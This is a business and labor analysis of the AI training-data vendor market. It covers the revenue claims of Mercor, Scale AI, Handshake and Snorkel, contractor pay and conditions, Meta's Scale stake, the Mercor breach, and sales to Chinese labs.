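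*一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* ("A campus recruiting platform's billion-dollar AI training business"; 虎嗅网, 2026) recounts an example Lord gave on a podcast. A lab finds that its model can't do a certain job in the oil industry. Handshake looks for someone who has done that job, works out which files and programs the person uses, and turns those files and programs into an RL environment.

The Information reported in April 2026 that Handshake's gross run rate from AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier. At the end of August, Lord still put it at about $1 billion, though he said he could see it reaching $2 billion. Either growth had slowed sharply after April or his figure was imprecise.

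Experts receive 60 to 70% of that billion, according to 虎嗅网, which estimates that Handshake keeps about $300 million. A Sacra estimate for April implies a similar figure. In *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, Asplund puts revenue for the whole company at $1.1 billion gross and $450 million net. Both numbers include about $150 million from recruiting, none of which goes to contractors, so the AI business keeps about $300 million.

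micro1 shows how little capital this model needs. It started in 2022, had raised only $41.6 million by August 2026, and took its gross run rate from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to Contrary Research. Like Mercor, it recruits experts and sends them to labs.

On October 9, 2026, micro1 said it would also spend $1 billion over 12 months on companies' internal data, with capital from Citi and Hercules Capital. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, lists the data micro1 wants, including operating procedures, customer records, project histories and notes on how teams made decisions. micro1 will use this data to build RL environments. It would start from an office's real files, while Handshake has experts reconstruct them.

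Qualifying companies earn more than $100,000, and those with highly unusual data more than $1 million. At those minimum rates, $1 billion would pay for between 1,000 and 10,000 deals. The plan is a large risk for a company whose customers spend $500 million a year, since it must also pay its experts out of that money. micro1 says it removes personal information "when relevant", which leaves much to its own judgement. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a Paris competitor that also licenses corporate data and builds simulated workplaces from it.

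### Turing, Labelbox and Snorkel AI

Turing started in 2018 as a service that matched software engineers with companies. In 2022 OpenAI hired it to help train Codex, a model that writes code, and it has since moved into RL environments and work outside coding. Contrary Research reports that Turing has a pool of more than 3 million developers and annual recurring revenue of about $300 million, but doesn't date the revenue figure. No 2026 revenue figure is public. Turing's last known valuation was $2.2 billion, in March 2025.

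Labelbox and Snorkel AI both began by selling software to people who made their own training data. Labelbox now also recruits experts through a network called Alignerr. Sacra treats Labelbox as a niche competitor to Mercor. There is no public 2026 revenue figure for Labelbox.

Researchers from Stanford founded Snorkel in 2019 to automate data labeling with statistical methods. In 2025 it switched to selling finished data sets, and it now relies on tens of thousands of human experts. It also sells rubrics and simulated workstations.

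When two of its reviewers give the same answer different scores, Snorkel usually takes this as a sign that the rubric is inconsistent and revises it. Revising the rubric is sensible, but the study of HealthBench's physicians suggests it won't remove most disagreements.

The change has paid off so far. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, said in September that the company had grown more than 18-fold in nearly a year, to a run rate of $375 million, which implies that it started at about $20 million (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

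### Why headline revenues mislead

Suppose a lab pays a vendor $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the lawyer receives $67. The vendor's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $33. A software company with $100 of revenue might keep most of it, so comparing that revenue with the vendor's gross revenue makes the vendor look about three times as large as it should.

Run rates are a second source of distortion. Palazzolo explains in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* that annualized revenue typically means the past month's revenue times 12. Mercor ended 2025 at a run rate of $760 million, by Sacra's estimate, but took in only about $361 million during the year. A fast-growing company can honestly report such a figure, but the calculation assumes that last month's orders will repeat, and labs buy much of this work project by project.

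| Vendor | Revenue | Date | Gross or net | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Unknown | Annual | Contrary Research |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Unknown | Annual | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | $614 million | January to June 2026 | Gross | Half-year | Company documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | October 2026 | Gross | Run-rate | Sacra estimate |
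| Handshake (AI only) | Nearly $1 billion | April 2026 | Gross | Run-rate | The Information, from unnamed sources |
| Handshake (AI only) | About $300 million | August 2026 | Net | Probably run-rate | 虎嗅网 |
| micro1 | $500 million | August 2026 | Gross | Run-rate | Contrary Research |
| Turing | About $300 million | Undated | Unknown | Run-rate | Company figure in Contrary Research |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million | September 2026 | Unknown | Run-rate | Chief executive, quoted by Deutscher |
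| Labelbox | None public | | | | |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Unknown | Annual | Company statement |

Even the Surge row is uncertain, because Sacra calls the same $1.2 billion an annualized figure. The column's total would not give the size of the market, because some money could be counted twice. When Scale hired engineers through Mercor in 2024, a lab's payment to Scale could count as Scale's revenue, and part of it could count again as Mercor's.

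The published market estimates are no better. Contrary Research cites one of $2.6 billion for all data labeling in 2026, which is less than Mercor's run rate alone. Contrary's own calculation gives $35 billion to $70 billion, but it depends on a guess by Turing's chief executive about how much labs spend on data.

The difference between gross and net revenue matters most for valuations. Mercor's $20 billion valuation is about 7 times its October run rate of $3 billion, while Snorkel's $3.5 billion valuation is about 9 times its run rate of $375 million, so Mercor is cheaper relative to gross revenue. At a 33% margin, Mercor keeps about $1 billion, and its valuation is about 20 times that. Snorkel hasn't said how much of its revenue goes to experts, so it's unclear which company is cheaper relative to net revenue.

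### Contractors carry the risk

Labs order data in bursts. They need several hundred people for an experiment and may need none of them a month later. Vendors can afford this because they use contractors.

The same vendor, billing $100 an hour and paying $67, keeps $330,000 in a month with 10,000 hours of work. If the next month brings only 2,000 hours, it keeps $66,000, which still leaves something for overheads. If it had employed those people on fixed salaries, it would have collected $200,000 that month, paid out $670,000 and lost $470,000. When the workers are contractors, those left without work bear that loss. Contrary Research considers this arrangement a large part of how Surge grew profitably without outside investors.

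Experts earn a high hourly rate for an uncertain number of hours. Sacra puts Mercor's average pay above $85 an hour, which would be about $177,000 a year for full-time work. But if two thirds of a run rate of $2 billion to $3 billion goes to the 30,000 or so contractors active each week, that comes to $44,000 to $67,000 a year per position, or 10 to 15 hours a week at $85 an hour. This is a rough average. Some people surely prefer a side job, and the 30,000 are not the same people every week.

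Conditions lower down the market are better documented. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a study of American data workers by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), whose members are Alphabet staff and contractors. They surveyed 160 workers and conducted 15 interviews between April and July 2025, and the union announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The organizers tested the survey on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Most respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI or WeLocalize, so the study provides little evidence about the doctors and lawyers at Mercor.

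Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would average $11.76 an hour.

More than half of respondents were also unpaid for the tests they took to qualify for work, and a former worker on Scale's Outlier said people could pass a test and then get no work. Another worker had two hours per task to make a chatbot break its rules, and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker lost three months to what seemed to be an automated flag, until a manager stepped in.

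This also affects the labs, because rushed workers make worse data. More than half of respondents with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Even so, many wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. Remote work with flexible hours suits people who are ill, disabled or caring for someone, and 34% of respondents reported a disability.

Workers are also suing Scale in California over wages. In a class action filed in San Francisco by May 2025, workers accuse Surge of wrongly treating full-time staff as contractors and of owing them millions of dollars. Surge calls the suit "without merit" and is still fighting it. If Surge loses, it may have to treat its workers as employees, with benefits and paid leave, and would then bear much more of the cost when a lab stops ordering.

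## Why AI labs change vendors: Meta's stake in Scale AI and what followed

AI labs can drop a vendor almost as easily as a vendor can drop a contractor. Sometimes they cut back for financial reasons, as OpenAI did with Invisible's contractors in 2023. Trust became a second reason in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and Scale's other customers had to consider whether a competitor might learn what they were working on.

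### What a vendor learns

Labs often share proprietary data and prototype products with Scale, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report. Anyone who ranks a prototype's answers all day learns its strengths and weaknesses.

A vendor can also infer a lab's plans from its orders. If a lab suddenly asks for 50 actuaries and several hundred insurance tasks, the vendor can guess what the lab wants its next model to be good at, perhaps months before the lab's competitors can.

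Rubrics may be the most useful data for a competitor. A ranking shows only that one answer is better than another, while a rubric gives the reasons in a form that another lab could immediately use for training. Another lab could also train directly on the tasks and graders from an RL environment. Leaked test questions make a test less reliable, because a model trained on them can pass without having the skill.

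A vendor can hide a lab's name from its contractors, as Mercor did on Katya's rubric project. But Mercor's managers must have known the name, and hiding it from contractors doesn't protect a lab from the vendor's own executives.

### Why labs can leave quickly

Two of Reuters' sources said Google could move its work away from Scale quickly because of how data-labeling contracts are structured, but they did not describe the terms. Labs buy much of this work project by project, so a lab can leave a vendor by not ordering more work.

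An AI lab that changes vendors usually has others already. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Paris conference in June 2025, "We don't just buy from Scale" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also runs some experiments on its own tools, and for those a new vendor only has to supply people.

Contractors can also move between vendors. Most have no guaranteed hours, so it makes sense for them to sign up with several, and a physician who wrote rubrics through Scale in May could write them through Mercor in July.

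When a lab switches vendors, the new workers still have to learn its instructions, and their ratings may not match the old team's, since even InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with one another. But a lab that already uses four vendors can drop one and shift its work to the other three without starting from scratch.

### Meta's deal with Scale

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% stake in Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion, roughly twice its previous valuation. The shares carry no voting power, according to AllMind's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*, a machine-written news summary. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" lab. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that he took roughly ten employees with him.

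Wang's move was arguably more worrying for the other labs than Meta's stake. A shareholder without votes can't order Scale to hand over a customer's files. But Wang had run the company that Google and OpenAI hired, and now he was building models to compete with theirs. Scale AI (2026) still listed him as chairman of its board in July 2026.

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, five sources told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties and had already talked to several of Scale's rivals that week. Microsoft was also backing away, and one source said that Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not reply.

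OpenAI seemed to change its position within a week. Friar said in Paris that it would keep working with Scale because innovation would slow down "if we ice each other out". Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out and said the process had begun before the deal (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*).

Scale responded that it was committed to protecting customers' data. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told employees and customers that the company was independent and was not "winding down". In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Droege gave "shifts in market demand" as one reason for the cuts, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*.

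That November, Scale's finance chief said "we're still in business with all our customers", according to a CNBC report that appears in Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). He declined to discuss individual customers. His statement seems to conflict with OpenAI's announcement five months earlier, unless OpenAI was still buying a little from Scale or had come back.

### Scale after the deal

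Scale told Forbes that its revenue grew by as much as 15% in 2025, to just under $1 billion. Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) says that the data business did best in the second half of 2025, after the Meta deal, and is now profitable.

Both statements come from Scale, and neither includes how much Meta pays it. Meta was already a customer before it bought its stake, so Scale could have lost several labs and still grown if Meta ordered more. If Google had spent half of its planned $200 million by the time it left, Scale's other customers would have paid about $900 million in 2025, up 25% from $720 million in 2024. Some of that increase came from the applications business, which builds AI systems for companies and governments and more than doubled its revenue in the second half of the year. Scale has not published enough to tell whether the rest came from Meta.

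Meta itself used vendors other than Scale. It was a large customer of Surge before the deal, and by early 2026 it was also buying from Mercor. Since even Scale's part-owner used other vendors, fear of Meta can't be the only reason labs looked elsewhere.

Scale now expects to grow mostly outside the labs. Its applications business should overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Francis deSouza, the former Google Cloud executive, became CEO in August 2026.

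In early December, Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which serves the big labs. It said it was still investing in that business and restructuring the team around what customers need. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team works for. If that is current, they either never left completely or have returned. The 2025 layoffs imply that Scale had about 1,400 staff before them, and by mid-2026 it had about 1,300 full-time staff. It is aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, about a third of Mercor's run rate in October.

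### Did the deal drive customers away?

Meta's stake in Scale probably led Google to start moving its work elsewhere. Google had planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, which a customer about to leave doesn't usually do, but in the week of the deal it set out to move all its key contracts. It had been adding other vendors for more than a year, so it might have been leaving anyway. Reuters' sources also said that labs competing with Meta feared exposing their research priorities and plans. All of this evidence comes from unnamed people.

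OpenAI's case is different. Its spokesperson said that over the previous six to twelve months it had decided that Scale lacked the expertise it needed for reasoning models and agents, which puts the start of the withdrawal between June and December 2024. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* accepts this explanation. OpenAI had some reason to avoid a public quarrel with Meta, but Reuters' sources also said that it had pulled back months before the deal, though the deal may have hastened the end. OpenAI spent far less with Scale than Google did, so its early departure does little to explain why most of the money moved.

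Other signs suggest that Scale was already falling behind before Meta's investment. The December 2025 feature *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge's revenue had overtaken Scale's by 2024. An undated newsletter from The Information says that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets "last year". If that means 2024, Scale was in trouble before the deal, but if it means 2025, the deal could have caused the shortfall. Without a date, the newsletter is not strong evidence either way.

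Demand was also moving towards experts, whom Scale had not originally recruited. Friar said in Paris that smarter models needed "real expertise". Scale had hired nurses and people with doctorates by then, but OpenAI was turning to newer vendors such as Mercor, according to one of Metz's sources.

The deal therefore explains Google's exit better than it explains the decline in Scale's standing, and it explains even less of the growth of Scale's rivals. Mercor's run rate rose by about $725 million during 2025, by Sacra's estimates, and Handshake's AI business added nearly $1 billion between April 2025 and April 2026. Their combined gain of about $1.7 billion is more than eight times what Google had planned to spend with Scale and nearly twice Scale's 2024 revenue. Scale's own revenue also didn't fall, so most of this growth must have been new spending by labs, and the rivals would have had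 much of it without Meta's deal.

### What the rivals claimed

Scale's competitors described the deal as a turning point for the industry. Jonathan Siddharth, Turing's chief executive, said neutrality was "no longer optional, it's essential" for leading labs. Mercor's Brendan Foody reported "a huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale. These competitors were all trying to win those customers, so their claims need checking against later figures.

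Handshake's Garrett Lord said that demand had "tripled overnight". That may well be true, but it explains little of the company's growth. Handshake's AI business had a run rate of no more than $10 million that April, so tripling it would give at most $30 million, and nearly all of its growth came over the following months.

Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, made the boldest forecast, telling Reuters that the company would "probably generate hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of 2025 from customers leaving Scale. Labelbox has not announced such a result, though it would have had good reason to if the forecast had come true.

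The claim about Mercor has better support. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* concludes that Mercor "clearly benefited" after many labs stopped working with Scale, but nobody has published how much of Mercor's revenue came from former Scale customers.

There is no public evidence that Invisible gained any of the work that left Scale AI. Reuters' report on the departures quoted the heads of Turing, Labelbox, Handshake and Mercor and did not mention Invisible. Invisible may have gained some work without it becoming public, since labs rarely name their vendors and its 2025 revenue is not public. It was well placed to compete because it already worked for OpenAI and no lab was known to own a stake in it. But its funding announcement three months later was mostly about its enterprise business.

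Labs can also hire their own data labelers instead of using a vendor. Foody said that many wanted to do this to keep their data secure, though he had an interest in this because Mercor sells recruiting. This hurts Invisible and its rivals, because the work leaves the market instead of moving to a more neutral vendor.

### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, Mercor also had a leak. Hackers had put malicious code into a version of LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to many different AI models, and the code exposed companies that installed that version to attack. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach, and the LiteLLM attack affected thousands of other firms, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain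 Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents.

The hackers are said to have stolen four terabytes of data. *Mercor breach* (2026), a blog post based on published reports, says that this includes training data, rubrics and preference rankings that Mercor's contractors made for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. The post is a second-hand source and does not verify the four-terabyte figure. If its account is right, the hackers got the kind of material that Scale's customers had feared Meta might see.

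Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesman confirmed that it was investigating. Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* reports that OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether the hackers had obtained its data sets. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic was investigating too, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which also describes a class action over the breach covering more than 40,000 people.

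A separate suit raised the opposite worry, that secrets were reaching the labs. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients, and of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*.

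Mercor kept growing despite this. Its revenue averaged about $100 million a month in the first half of 2026, and its annual run rate of $3 billion in October equals about $250 million a month. In July, its top customers still included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both investigated the breach.

Most labs seem to have been more forgiving of an actual leak at Mercor than of a possible one at Scale. The most likely reason is that a vendor can fix its security, while Meta will have an interest in its competitors' plans for as long as it owns shares in Scale. Labs may also have found Mercor's experts harder to replace by 2026. If so, labs weigh trust against the quality of the data and how soon they need it.

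### Sales to Chinese labs

A vendor that no lab owns can sell to all labs, including Chinese ones. Forbes reported on August 5, 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data vendors. That figure is a rough guess at best, because the newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two data-labeling entrepreneurs who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

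The known deals account for only about 15% of the estimated $500 million. Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from Chinese labs in the second quarter of 2026. If that quarter brought in half of its $614 million for the first six months, Chinese labs paid it about $6 million, or $25 million at an annual rate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Either other vendors sell far more to Chinese customers than these two do, or the estimate is too high.

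American labs sometimes cut their spending, and The Information describes expanding into new regions and consulting for large companies as ways for vendors to make up the lost revenue. Appen, an older Australian vendor, increasingly works for Chinese labs.

American labs have reason to be uneasy about this. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that expert data is a large part of why models kept improving after labs had used up most of the web. The data Tencent wanted to buy included material on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. A vendor that has learned from an American lab how to write good cybersecurity tasks could write better ones for Tencent without sharing any files, and a confidentiality clause would do little to prevent it.

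The newsletter describes the individual deals as closer to ordinary business expansion than to a scandal. Mercor's Chinese customers account for 2% of its revenue, so it could drop them with little harm if an American lab objected. AfterQuery would find that much harder. Invisible has not published how much, if anything, it sells to Chinese labs.
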